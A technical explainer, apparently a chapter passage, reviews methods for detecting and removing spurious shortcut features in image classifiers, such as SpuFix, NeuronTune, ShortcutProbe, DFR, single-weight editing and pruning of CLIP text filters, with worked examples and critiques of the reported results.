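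Singla and Feizi warned that their procedure might miss signals without a distinct location, such as gender or race. Comparing the pictures at the two extremes partly addresses this, because it can suggest which property of a face matters, while a heatmap can show only that the unit uses the face. The name given to that property is still a hypothesis, since the two sets of pictures may also differ in other ways.

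### Principal components and SpuFix

Inspecting the top five units can fail if they all respond to much the same thing. For hummingbirds, the top five units in Singla and Feizi's network responded to similar images, and none revealed the bird feeder that is visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training images. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues found the feeder by inspecting combinations of units.

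For each class, they multiply every activation by its weight to get the units' contributions to the class score, c(x). They then apply principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions along which the contributions vary most across the class's training images. A component with direction v_l contributes

α_l(x) = (sum of the entries of v_l) × (c(x) − c̄) · v_l

where c̄ is the class average. Suppose there are two units, and an image's contributions exceed the average by 5 and 0. If the directions are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), the components contribute 1.4 × 3 = 4.2 and 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. These add up to 5, the amount by which the image's class score exceeds the average. The components therefore divide the same score along different lines.

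Neuhaus and colleagues took the 128 components with the most variance in each class. For each component, they altered a plain grey image to raise α. They kept the ten components whose generated images the network most confidently assigned to the class. A labeller marked a component as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the class object, the five training images with the highest α consistently showed the same thing, and the heatmaps lay mostly off the class object.

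This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. The labeller, a machine-learning researcher, marked 337 components. A second person checked these and rejected 15, leaving 322 in 230 classes. The agreement rate of about 96% does not account for any shortcuts the first labeller missed.

Neuhaus and colleagues call a shortcut harmful if it makes a network predict a class when the object is absent. They searched nine million photographs for examples and found feeders without hummingbirds, graffiti without freight cars and eucalyptus without koalas. Four networks, only one of them adversarially trained, all assigned these pictures to the missing object's class. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a heatmap, and real photographs avoid the unfamiliar look of edited images.

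Their repair, SpuFix, subtracts the positive part of each flagged component from the class score:

new score = f_k(x) − Σ_l max(α_l(x), 0)

If the first component in the example were flagged, the score would fall by 4.2. The correction applies to one class at a time, so removing a flower component from one class would leave it available to the daisy class. To transfer the correction to another network, Neuhaus and colleagues find the direction in that network's contributions that varies most closely with α over the class's training images. No retraining is necessary.

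They tested it on 100 shortcuts, with 75 photographs of each that contain the shortcut but not the object. An AUC of 1 would mean that genuine pictures of the class always get a higher probability than these photographs. For four networks trained only on standard ImageNet:

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet50 | 57.4% | 56.8% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
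| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ViT-B | 81.1% | 81.1% | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |

The correction works much better in the network where the labeller found the components, probably because the matched directions capture only part of each shortcut in the other networks. ConvNeXt-L gained only 0.016, although it started at 0.803 and had room to improve. The test is also hard by design, since it uses only photographs that at least two of four reference networks, including the ResNet50, had misclassified.

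### Do people notice a shortcut they don't expect?

All these procedures rely on someone recognising a cue as foreign to the class. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut to people who don't already know about it. They gave the training images of one class a spurious signal, which was a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes. They classed a network as spurious if more than 85% of these predictions switched to the altered class, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for any class or signal.

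They first compared heatmaps with an ideal one that highlights only the spurious signal, using a similarity index that is 1 for identical images. For hand X-rays with a tag, four heatmap methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 on the spurious network. For blur, they scored 0.13 to 0.35 across three tasks, so these methods would fail even if the user suspected blur. Normal networks ignored the tag, but their heatmaps for tagged X-rays still scored 0.46 to 0.61. A heatmap that highlights a suspicious object is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the object, so it is worth adding checks like Neuhaus and colleagues' photographs.

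Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to judge a dog-breed classifier. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend it for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some knew that there might be spurious signals and others did not. They saw one of three kinds of explanation or only the predictions. SmoothGrad produces heatmaps, TCAV scores a class's sensitivity to concepts that the user defines, and influence functions rank the training images that most affect a prediction. The median ratings were:

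| Shown to participants | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, not warned | Spurious model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who were warned and saw TCAV explanations rejected the spurious model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective when the user doesn't know the spurious signal. But among people who weren't warned, those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the spurious model a median rating one point below the normal model's, so these explanations may have raised some doubt, though not enough for people to reject the model. Influence functions didn't produce this difference.

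*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation methods. The score can show that an explanation contains information about a shortcut, but not that a person would notice it.

Inspecting units is easier than the task Adebayo and colleagues gave their participants. Explaining a prediction exposes a shortcut only if the chosen image contains it, and someone who doesn't know the shortcut can't choose such an image on purpose. If some unit or component responds to the shortcut, sorting images by its activation brings the ones that contain the shortcut to the top. The inspector still has to see and name what those images share, which is easy for feeders and graffiti but not for a slight blur.

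### Comparing correct and wrong predictions

The network's own errors offer a way to find candidates without an inspector. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, score unit i for class y as

δ_i^y = median activation on misclassified images of class y − median activation on correctly classified images of class y

They flag a unit if δ is above 0 for any class, set its output to zero and then retrain the last layer. For example, a unit that responds to land is flagged because it is more active on misclassified waterbirds, which mostly stand on land, than on correctly classified ones, which are mostly on water. A unit that responds to water is flagged because it is more active on misclassified landbirds than on correctly classified ones.

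The justification comes from a linear model with labels +μ and −μ, in which the shortcut usually agrees with the label but sometimes has the opposite sign. Suppose that the errors are the images where it has the opposite sign, and that core features are equally strong in correct and wrong predictions. The core parts then cancel, and

δ_i ≈ −2μ s_i

where s_i measures how far the unit's weights align with the shortcut's usual direction. A positive δ marks a unit that pushes towards the label when the shortcut is misleading.

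Both assumptions can fail. A waterbird shaped like a landbird may be misclassified because it excites units that detect landbird shapes, and the criterion then flags those units although they detect core features. The threshold of 0 also flags units by chance. A unit unrelated to the errors would have a positive δ for a given class about half the time. If the differences are independent, it would be flagged for at least one class about 75% of the time with two classes, and almost always with nine. Zheng, Ye and Zhang argue that a unit flagged for one class can't be a core contributor to another in a well-defined task, but Moayeri and colleagues' figure of 63.8% contradicts this for ImageNet.

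NeuronTune nevertheless performs well on the standard benchmarks. The choice of images for flagging units makes a large difference to worst-group accuracy:

| Procedure | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet50 | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| Retrain last layer with balanced classes, no units suppressed | 82.7% | 53.9% |
| Flag units on training images | 78.0% | 58.5% |
| Flag units on validation images | 92.2% | 83.1% |
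| Flag on half the validation images, retrain on the other half | 92.5% | 87.3% |

On Waterbirds, using the training images to flag units works worse than flagging none. A network that has memorised its training data makes few errors on it, and those errors may be unusual cases. If it makes no errors in some class, the first median doesn't exist. Validation images avoid these problems, but in Waterbirds their backgrounds are evenly split, so the errors include far more cases where the shortcut fails than errors on ordinary held-out data would. Part of the gain on this benchmark may come from that balance.

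Zheng, Ye and Zhang also tried scaling the flagged units down instead of removing them. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 87.3% with the units' outputs set to zero, 71.5% with them multiplied by 0.2, and 73.0% with no suppression. Retraining can undo partial suppression, because multiplying the last layer's weights for those units by five restores the original signal.

In their linear model, the retrained network improves because its weight on the core feature moves closer to the ideal value, while its total weight on the shortcut stays the same. The proof also assumes that every unit carries the core and spurious features in about equal measure, so there are no purely spurious units to find, and a flagged unit is better understood as one that contributes to errors.

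### Searching for a shared subspace

A shortcut may be spread over many units that each have an unremarkable δ. In *ShortcutProbe* (2025), Zheng, Ye and Zhang search for directions instead of individual units. They collect the images that the network assigns to class y, both correctly and incorrectly, and look for a small subspace of the final activations that is enough to produce the prediction in both cases. If landbirds on water and waterbirds on water are both classified as "waterbird", the subspace should contain whatever they share.

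The columns of a matrix A span the subspace, and P = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ projects an image's activations v onto it. The search chooses A to minimise

average of ℓ(h(Pv), y) + η · average of ‖Pv − v‖²

where h is the last layer, ℓ is the prediction error, y is the class that the network predicted and η is a constant. The first term requires the projection alone to give the same answer as the full activations, and the second keeps the projection close to them. Zheng, Ye and Zhang then retrain the last layer so that its error is low on the full activations and high on the projection.

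The criterion assumes that any features the misclassified images share with the class are spurious. Like NeuronTune, it has trouble with lookalikes, because a landbird with a duck-like bill could add the bill to the subspace.

The method also needs images that the network misclassifies. To ensure it has some, it sorts the images in each class by prediction error and treats the half with higher error as misclassified, even if the network classified every image correctly. With a 5% error rate, at least 90% of that half would be correct predictions. The method reduces this share by keeping only the most confident predictions in each half. A confident correct prediction has a low error, so confident predictions in the higher-error half are more likely to be wrong. This selection can't find misclassified images if there are none, and building the set from Waterbirds training images brought little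 improvement.

With half the validation set, worst-group accuracy rose from 80.3% to 90.8% on Waterbirds, from 45.6% to 83.4% on CelebA and from 22.0% to 75.0% on CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset where race and gender are the shortcuts. Much of this gain comes from retraining on new images, since Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer retraining reached 90.3%, 72.2% and 72.7% with the same images and only class labels. The difference between the two methods is large compared with the variation between runs only on CelebA.

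An ablation on CheXpert also casts doubt on whether the method finds shortcuts. Replacing the learned subspace with a random one still improved worst-group accuracy over retraining without any subspace, so better accuracy doesn't prove that the learned directions correspond to race or gender. The method worked best with six directions, which is also the number of shortcut attributes in the data, but this match doesn't show that any direction corresponds to a particular attribute.

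ShortcutProbe also doesn't produce a list of filters. An engineer could derive one from the diagonal of P, whose entries lie between 0 and 1 and add up to the number of directions. With six directions in a ResNet50's 2,048 final units, the average entry is about 0.003. A few entries near 1 would identify specific units. If all the entries were about equal, no short list of units would capture the subspace.

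### Shortcuts that cause no visible errors

Errors are most useful for finding candidate filters when one shortcut causes most of them, as on Waterbirds. On ImageNet, errors also come from similar breeds, multiple objects and wrong labels. When Moayeri and colleagues retrained last layers on misclassified ImageNet images, the gap between high- and low-ranking images did not close, and validation accuracy fell more than with their own method. They didn't compare activations as NeuronTune does, but the result suggests that errors in a broad data set are a poor sample of shortcut failures.

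The coloured patches in ISIC show how an error-based score can miss a strong shortcut. Nauta and colleagues' classifier correctly classified nearly all benign lesions with patches but only about half of those without. In their test set, patches therefore appear in about 61% of the correctly classified benign images and in almost none of the misclassified ones. A filter that responds only to patches has a high median activation on the correct predictions and a median of zero on the errors, so its δ for "benign" is negative. No malignant image has a patch, so the filter's δ for "malignant" is zero. NeuronTune would keep this filter and treat it as useful for recognising benign lesions.

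More held-out data from the same source wouldn't change this, because it would still lack malignant lesions with patches, which are the cases that would reveal the shortcut. Learning a mask without naming filters would have the same problem, unless the method also damps features it hasn't identified. Someone inspecting the filters would have a better chance of finding the shortcut, because a patch filter that contributes strongly to "benign" would rank high for that class, and the images that activate it most would show coloured discs beside the lesions.

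## Switching off the flagged filters

Scoring produces a list of filters that may be responsible for a shortcut, and the natural test is to switch them off and measure accuracy again. The argument for removing a filter because it responds to the coloured patch combines three separate claims: the filter responds to the shortcut, the classifier uses that response, and removing the filter makes the network more robust.

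In the last layer of a ResNet, simple arithmetic separates these claims. Let Δ_i be the change in unit i when someone adds a patch to an image, and let w_i be the unit's weight for "benign" minus its weight for "malignant". The patch then changes the margin (the benign score minus the malignant score) by

Σ_i w_i Δ_i

Unit i responds to the patch if Δ_i isn't zero, and the classifier uses that response if w_i Δ_i isn't zero. Whether removing the unit helps depends on the other terms in the sum, how close each image's margin is to zero, and what the unit contributes besides its response to the patch.

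### Features that are readable but unused

In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network keeps information that its task doesn't require. They gave each picture in FashionMNIST, a collection of small clothing images, one of ten colours. They trained five small networks at six levels of correlation between colour and type of clothing. Each network had three convolutional layers followed by a two-layer classifier. They then fitted a linear probe, a simple model, to predict the colour from the activations entering the classifier.

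The probe could detect the colour even when the colours were random and therefore useless for recognising clothes. Any method that measures only response could give a high score to a filter that responds to colour in such a network, but removing that filter would not make the network less reliant on colour.

To find out whether the classifier used the colour, Walker and colleagues fitted a second probe to what they call centroids. The centroid of an image x is

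μ(x) = J(x)ᵀ 1

where J(x) contains the derivative of every classifier output with respect to every incoming activation, and 1 is a column of ones. Each entry of μ(x) is therefore the sensitivity of the summed outputs to one activation. The second probe could read the colour only to the extent that colour was relevant to the task.

This method needs at least one nonlinear layer after the units being tested. If only a linear layer follows, as in a ResNet, the derivatives are the layer's weights, so the centroid is identical for every image and a probe can't learn anything from it. In that case, the products w_i Δ_i can be used directly, without a probe.

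Walker and colleagues also prove that a feature can be readable from a layer without affecting the output. A later layer might give the relevant activations zero weight, or add a constant so negative that its units output zero for every image. The two sets of images that were separable in the earlier layer then have identical activations in the later one.

The terminology in this area is confusing. Walker and colleagues call a feature spurious if the network extracts it but doesn't use it, which makes it harmless. In most work on pruning, however, a spurious feature is one that pruning should remove. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses "spurious correlation" for the pattern in the data and "shortcut" only if the model relies on that pattern.

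### Zero and average ablation

Ablation replaces a unit's output with a constant to see what changes. The usual constants are zero and the unit's average output, and they can produce different results.

Suppose a unit outputs about 4 on every image and has a weight of 0.5. Setting it to zero lowers every margin by about 2, which can change the diagnosis of any image near the boundary, even if the unit has nothing to do with patches. Setting it to its average of 4 leaves the typical margin unchanged and removes only the variation between images. In the last layer, the two methods differ by a constant, w_i times the average output, so zero ablation is average ablation plus a shift in the decision threshold, which can be removed by refitting the layer's constant term. In earlier layers, the altered value passes through nonlinear steps, so no single correction removes the difference.

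Average ablation can apply part of a shortcut's effect to every image. If a filter outputs 5 when a patch is present and 0 otherwise, its average output on the ISIC training images is about 2.1, because about 41% of them contain a patch. Average ablation would therefore give every lesion, including malignant ones without a patch, about two-fifths of the push towards "benign" that a real patch provides. Zero ablation would make the network treat every image as free of patches, which is what the engineer wants.

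If the images have tags for the shortcut, the engineer can use the average activation over images without it. This gives 0 for the patch filter and 4 for the unit that is always active. Every picture in Waterbirds shows either land or water, so there are no neutral images to average over. The average over equal numbers of land and water pictures is a reasonable substitute, although it may be a value that no real picture produces.

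### Redundant filters

Removing one filter may change little because others carry the same signal. Suppose three last-layer units each output 4 when a patch is present, each has a weight of 0.5, and the lesion itself contributes −3 to the margin. A positive total means "benign":

```
no unit removed      2 + 2 + 2 - 3 =  3    benign
one unit removed     2 + 2 - 3     =  1    benign
two units removed    2 - 3         = -1    malignant
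```

Removing any one unit leaves the wrong diagnosis unchanged, so an engineer who tests the units one at a time may conclude that none of them matters. Removing them cumulatively, starting with the highest-scoring unit, would show their joint effect. Recording the margin as well as the accuracy would also help, because the margin falls by 2 at the first removal.

Retraining can undo the effect of removing a redundant unit. If the engineer deletes one of the three units and retrains the last layer on data with the original correlation, the other two weights can grow from 0.5 to 0.75. The patch then contributes 2 × 0.75 × 4 = 6, as it did before. Retraining after pruning therefore needs data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

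### Removing high-scoring units on ISIC

Le and colleagues tested hard pruning directly on the skin-lesion images. In a trained ResNet18, they took the last-layer units with an s-score above 0.7, whose heatmaps fell mostly on the patch, and set their outgoing weights to zero without any retraining. They also fine-tuned the last layer on a dataset with balanced groups, both with and without these units. The accuracies are in per cent:

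| Network | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92 | 99 | 57 | 37 |
| High-scoring units removed | 90 | 100 | 59 | 40 |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 81 | 99 | 75 | 51 |
| Units removed, then last layer fine-tuned | 81 | 99 | 77 | 56 |

Malignant lesions with a patch are the group with the lowest accuracy in every row. Removing the units raises accuracy on this group from 37% to 40% without fine-tuning, and from 51% to 56% with it. Le and colleagues conclude that switching off these units improves robustness, but that the list is incomplete because they don't know how the units interact.

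The other columns cast some doubt on the cause of the 3-point gain. Accuracy also rises by 2 points on malignant lesions without a patch and falls by 2 points on benign ones without a patch. Removing a unit that is inactive when there is no patch can't change either figure, so at least some of the removed units must have been active on these images. Setting such units to zero can shift predictions towards "malignant", which would raise accuracy on malignant lesions with or without a patch. Setting the units to their average activation instead would show how much of the gain comes from this shift.

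The drop in accuracy from adding a patch measures reliance on the patch more directly than worst-group accuracy does. In the original network, accuracy on malignant lesions is 20 points lower with a patch than without. After pruning, it is still 19 points lower, which fits the idea that other units carry the same signal.

Fine-tuning raises worst-group accuracy by 14 points but also widens the gap to 24 points. Much of the improvement seems to come from the network classifying more lesions as malignant, since accuracy on benign lesions without a patch falls from 92% to 81%. Pruning before fine-tuning reduces the gap to 21 points. These gaps can be misleading, because the same change in margin flips more diagnoses when more images lie near the boundary. Comparing the margins directly would avoid this problem.

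### Judging a 3-point gain

The worst group contains 821 test images. If an accuracy p comes from n independent images, its standard error (the typical error due to which images happen to be in the test set) is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.37 × 0.63 / 821) ≈ 0.017

The figure for 40% is almost the same. If the two accuracies came from separate sets of images, the standard error of their difference would be √(0.017² + 0.017²), or about 0.024. The gain of 0.03 is about 1.25 times this, so chance could easily produce it.

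However, both networks classified the same 821 images, so this calculation can greatly overstate the uncertainty. A hard image is hard for both networks, and only the images on which they disagree carry information about which is better. Suppose that pruning corrects b diagnoses and spoils c others. A gain of 3 points means that b − c is about 25, and McNemar's test, which is designed for such pairs, compares this difference with its standard error under pure chance:

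z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

If pruning corrects 25 images and spoils none, z is 5, and chance is a very unlikely explanation. But if it corrects 150 and spoils 125, the net gain is still 25 and z is only 1.5. With that net gain, z falls below the usual cut-off of 1.96 when more than about 160 diagnoses change. Le and colleagues don't report how many changed, so the 3-point gain could be clear or unconvincing. The net gain is itself uncertain because the accuracies are rounded, and 37% and 40% are compatible with a gain of anywhere from about 17 to 32 images.

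The 5-point gain after fine-tuning is stronger evidence, since it is about two standard errors even without pairing. But each network was fine-tuned separately, and a paired test on one pair of networks can't show whether the gain would recur in another. The original ResNet18's worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 1 point across five training runs, while each pruning result is reported as a single number. A better experiment would train several networks, score and prune each one, and measure the gain in each.

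A controlled test would also remove the same number of randomly chosen units from each network. If random removal raised worst-group accuracy by 3 points too, the gain could not be attributed to the s-score.

### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues call their last-layer retraining deep feature reweighting (DFR). It fits the new weights by logistic regression on validation images with balanced groups. A second balanced set serves to choose the settings. Le and colleagues applied it to the same ResNet18 models and to the transformer ViT-B/16:

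| Network | Data set | Worst-group accuracy before | Worst-group accuracy after | Last-layer weights set to zero | Average s-score before | Average s-score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | ISIC | 37% | 71% | 80% | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| ResNet18 | Waterbirds | 46% | 82% | 52% | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| ViT-B/16 | ISIC | 16% | 76% | 89% | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| ViT-B/16 | Waterbirds | 66% | 86% | 37% | 0.14 | 0.14 |

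For ResNet18 on ISIC, worst-group accuracy rises by 34 points, compared with 3 points from removing the high-scoring units. However, average accuracy falls from 85% to 79%.

The two experiments with balanced data also gave different results, although both changed only the last layer. Fine-tuning reached 51% on the worst group, while DFR reached 71%. DFR used a different fitting method, chose its settings by group performance and set most of the weights to zero, and Le and colleagues don't separate the effects of these differences. The 20-point gap is four times the gain from pruning before fine-tuning, so any claim that pruning helps should be tested against a carefully fitted last layer.

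DFR doesn't alter the features, so it can't change any unit's s-score. It can change the average s-score only by disconnecting some units from the output. On ISIC, DFR cut four-fifths of the weights and the average barely moved, as would also happen if the weights were cut at random. Earlier work by the same three researchers compared DFR to pruning and found that it removed many units that encode spurious features, but the newer figures suggest that it removes many units of every kind.

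### Two explanations for the unchanged s-score

One possibility is that robustness depends less on removing shortcut units than on how the last layer combines them with others. Le and colleagues favour this explanation, and a small example shows how it could work. Suppose that unit A outputs 4 if a patch is present and 0 otherwise. Unit B is a mixed filter, which outputs 3 for a harmless-looking lesion and adds another 4 if a patch is present:

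| | Harmless-looking lesion, no patch | Harmless-looking lesion, patch |
|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0 | 4 |
| Unit B | 3 | 7 |
| 0.5A + 0.5B | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| B − A | 3 | 3 |

With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the patch adds 4 to the margin. With weights of −1 and 1, it adds nothing, and the signal from the lesion remains. Unit A would have a high s-score, yet the repair depends on keeping it. If an engineer deleted unit A first, no weight on unit B could separate the lesion from the patch. (Removing a direction in activation space, which a later section covers, deals with mixed filters more systematically.)

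The other possibility is that DFR does drop or weaken the units that matter, but the s-score doesn't identify them. The score measures where a unit's heatmap falls, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't reveal which feature the unit has learned. The transformer results give this explanation some support. The transformer's s-scores on ISIC were low even though it depended heavily on patches, and DFR raised its worst-group accuracy by 60 points while the average score rose slightly. Since the score detected little of the network's reliance on patches before DFR, it is unlikely to detect a reduction in that reliance afterward.

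The average is also flawed because it ignores the size of the weights. A patch unit whose weight falls from 0.5 to 0.001 has almost no influence left, but it still counts as much as any other connected unit.

The s-score is still somewhat informative in convolutional networks. PruSC, which learns a mask over a network's weights without identifying specific filters, reached 73% worst-group accuracy on ISIC and lowered ResNet18's average s-score from 0.40 to 0.18. But DFR reached nearly the same accuracy with an average of 0.39, so a low average isn't necessary for good worst-group accuracy, whichever explanation is right.

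Paired images could help decide between the two explanations. An engineer would add a patch to each test image, measure each unit's change Δ_i, and compare the products w_i Δ_i before and after DFR. If the products are still large but cancel because their signs differ, the last layer has learned to combine the units differently. If the large products are gone, DFR has in effect removed the shortcut units, and the s-score did not identify them. If their sum is still large, the gain in worst-group accuracy came from something else, such as a shifted threshold.

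### Editing a single weight

*Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization with Single-Weight Fictitious Class Unlearning* (Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reports large gains from changing only one weight per class. This is compatible with the argument about redundancy, that deleting one of many patch units should do little, because the method doesn't delete the connection.

It treats the shortcut as if it were a class of its own. The procedure is:

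1. Copy the network and replace the copy's last layer with one that predicts the shortcut, such as the background. Train only this layer.
2. Score every connection in the new layer for its importance to the shortcut class. The score multiplies the total activation by the total size of the gradients for that class, and favours connections that are active for few other classes.
3. Find the connection with the highest score and change the corresponding weight in the original network.

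If the original class has weights w and the chosen one is w_j, the replacement is

w_j′ = −(‖w‖² − w_j² + 1) / w_j

This formula makes the new decision surface perpendicular to the old one. The vector (w, −1) is perpendicular to the surface for a class score, and two surfaces meet at right angles if the dot product of their perpendicular vectors is zero. If only w_j changes, to w_j′, this condition becomes (‖w‖² − w_j²) + w_j w_j′ + 1 = 0. Solving for w_j′ gives the formula.

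Take weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and replace the first. The squares of the other two add up to 0.05, so the new weight is −1.05 / 0.5 = −2.1. A unit that used to support the class now counts strongly against it. Hakemi and colleagues soften this by mixing the old and new values:

final weight = r · w_j′ + (1 − r) · w_j

In the example, the final weight is zero at r = 0.19 and negative above that. The chosen r was about 13% for Waterbirds and 65% for CelebA. By the same formula, a weight can keep its sign at 13% only if its magnitude exceeds 0.39, and at 65% only if it exceeds 1.36. Weights in a last layer with 2,048 inputs are usually much smaller, so the edit probably reversed the sign in both cases.

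Reversing a weight can explain how one edit overcomes redundancy. In the earlier example with three patch units, each contributed 2 to the margin. Changing one weight from 0.5 to −1 makes the total −4 + 2 + 2 = 0, so the edited unit cancels the other two. All three units still detect the patch, but it no longer affects the diagnosis. This resembles the combination B − A and gives some support to the view that recombining units can work better than removing them.

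Cancellation depends on the units continuing to respond together. If an unusual patch raised the edited unit to 4 but the others only to 1, the total would be −4 + 0.5 + 0.5 = −3, and the patch would push the diagnosis towards "malignant". Deleting the unit avoids this problem because the unit then adds nothing to the total.

Hakemi and colleagues tested the method on ResNet50 with Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift. In MetaShift, the network learns to tell cats near sofas and beds from dogs near benches and bikes, and the test pictures show both animals near shelves. They list DFR's published results for comparison. The averages below are the worst-group accuracy plus the gap that they report:

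| Data set | Worst group, original | Worst group, edited | Worst group, DFR | Average, original | Average, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 75.3% | 93.2% | 92.9% | 99.7% | 95.1% |
| CelebA | 48.8% | 84.9% | 88.3% | 95.9% | 90.3% |
| MetaShift | 62.1% | 78.3% | 72.8% | 72.9% | 78.4% |

The gains are large, but the claim that the method needs no group information is hard to accept, because training the copied network requires shortcut labels. Hakemi and colleagues also chose the r that gave the smallest gap between average and worst-group accuracy, which requires knowing each group's accuracy. If they measured that gap on the test images, the results are somewhat optimistic. The choice of r matters because too large a value lowers accuracy for another group that relied on the same feature, and that group becomes the worst.

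In a separate check on CIFAR-10, changing one weight reduced accuracy on a chosen class almost to zero, with little loss of accuracy on the other classes. The edit is powerful, but this result is weak evidence that the chosen unit responds only to that class. A large negative weight lowers one class's score whenever the unit is active and leaves the other scores unchanged, so even a unit that responds to several classes could produce the same result.

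### Removing text filters from CLIP

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) reports a more encouraging test of removal. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading people's faces. The test used a ResNet50 version of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. Developers often reuse the features of such a model for other tasks, so a shortcut in CLIP can affect many classifiers.

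Kauffmann and colleagues first examined why CLIP treats two images as similar. CLIP represents each image as a list of numbers, and the similarity is the sum of the products of matching entries. Their method, BiLRP, extends the relevance rules that Yeom and colleagues used for pruning. It divides the similarity among pairs of regions, one from each image. For two pictures of garbage trucks, much of the similarity came from a text logo in the lower left corner. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn from altered copies of images without captions, relied on the trucks instead. CLIP probably learned to use text because it was trained to match images to captions, and text in a picture often helps to identify its caption.

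They then trained a simple classifier on CLIP's features to distinguish eight kinds of truck, and inserted a logo into every test image. To repair the model, they removed the activation maps that responded most strongly to text in one of CLIP's early layers. So this experiment did remove individual filters' outputs, whereas Le and colleagues cut connections at the end of the network. The accuracies were:

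| Features | Original images | Images with a logo |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| CLIP without the text maps | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Ordinary supervised network | 83.8% | 83.2% |

Removing the maps almost eliminated the damage from the logo and didn't reduce accuracy on the original images. The sampling error may be large. If the test used ImageNet's standard validation set, which has 50 images per class, the eight classes contain 400 images and the gain of 4.5 points represents 18 of them. Counting the images that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong would again show how reliable the gain is.

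The position of the removed maps may explain why this worked better than pruning on ISIC. If a few early maps supply the text signal to many later units, removing those maps removes the signal from all of those units, and the redundancy in the last layer no longer matters. Text also looks distinctive and is hardly needed to recognise trucks, whereas the ISIC patches are plain coloured shapes, so the early filters that respond to them may also respond to the colour and edges of a lesion. Neither experiment varied the layer, so the effect of position remains untested. Pruning the same network at several depths and measuring how much an inserted patch harms performance each time would test it.

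Kauffmann and colleagues argue for repairing the shared model, because otherwise every developer who builds on it has to find and fix the same shortcut. They report the repaired model's accuracy only on trucks, however, and removing CLIP's text maps could harm a classifier that needs to read logos, such as one that sorts product photographs by brand. The model's maintainer could keep both the original and repaired versions, or leave the maps in place and suppress them only for tasks where text is misleading.

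## Pruning without naming the filters

Kauffmann and colleagues could repair CLIP because they knew which activation maps responded to text. On ISIC, the list of high-scoring units was probably incomplete, and removing those units changed little. With a learned mask, a training procedure decides which weights to keep, so nobody has to identify the filters that respond to the shortcut. Whether the mask removes the shortcut depends on the images and loss used to train it.

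### Training a mask over frozen weights

The procedure freezes the trained weights and gives each weight w_i a score π_i, which is the only thing that training changes. At each step it computes

s_i = σ((π_i + noise) / τ)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the constant τ controls how sharply it does so. If s_i is above 0.5, the weight stays in the network for that step; otherwise a zero takes its place. A jump from 0 to 1 has no useful slope, so the procedure computes the network's output with the hard 0 or 1 but updates π_i as if it had used s_i. The loss is

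L = classification error + α Σ π_i

The second term lowers every score, so a weight remains only if removing it would raise the error enough to offset this. After training, the engineer fixes the mask, deletes the weights marked 0 and usually fine-tunes the rest.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, start every score π_i at 0.9. With the noise they use, a weight survives a given step with probability σ(π_i), which is about 0.71 at the start. Each step early in training therefore leaves out a different 29% or so of the weights.

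A mask over single weights can change what a filter detects without deleting the filter. For example, the red-edge filter described earlier ignores yellow edges only because of its green kernel, so setting that kernel to zero would make it respond to both. This could help with mixed filters, since a mask can cut a filter's link to an earlier channel that carries the patch and keep its link to one that carries the lesion. But it also makes the pruned network harder to inspect, because a description of the original filter may no longer fit the masked one.

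### Why an ordinary loss keeps the shortcut

Park, Lee and colleagues, in *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning*, use a small model to explain why a mask trained on skewed data tends to keep the shortcut. The label is +1 or −1. One core feature always equals the label, and each of several shortcut features equals it with probability p. This probability is above one half in training and exactly one half at test time. A linear classifier has already learned a weight for every feature, and α_i is the weight of shortcut i divided by the weight of the core feature. The mask keeps the core feature with probability π_0 and shortcut i with probability π_i. Then

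training error ≤ 2 exp( −2 (π_0 + (2p − 1) Σ α_i π_i)² / (4 Σ α_i² + 1) )

Raising any π_i lowers this bound as long as p is above one half, so fitting the mask to the training data favors keeping the shortcut weights. At test time 2p − 1 is zero, so keeping them no longer lowers the bound.

A second theorem covers counterexamples, which are shortcut values with the opposite sign to the label. If they make up a share φ of the shortcut values, the factor 2p − 1 becomes 2p(1 − φ) − 1, which reaches zero at φ = 1 − 1/(2p), or about 0.47 for p = 0.95. The shortcuts then agree with the label half the time, and the training bound equals the test bound.

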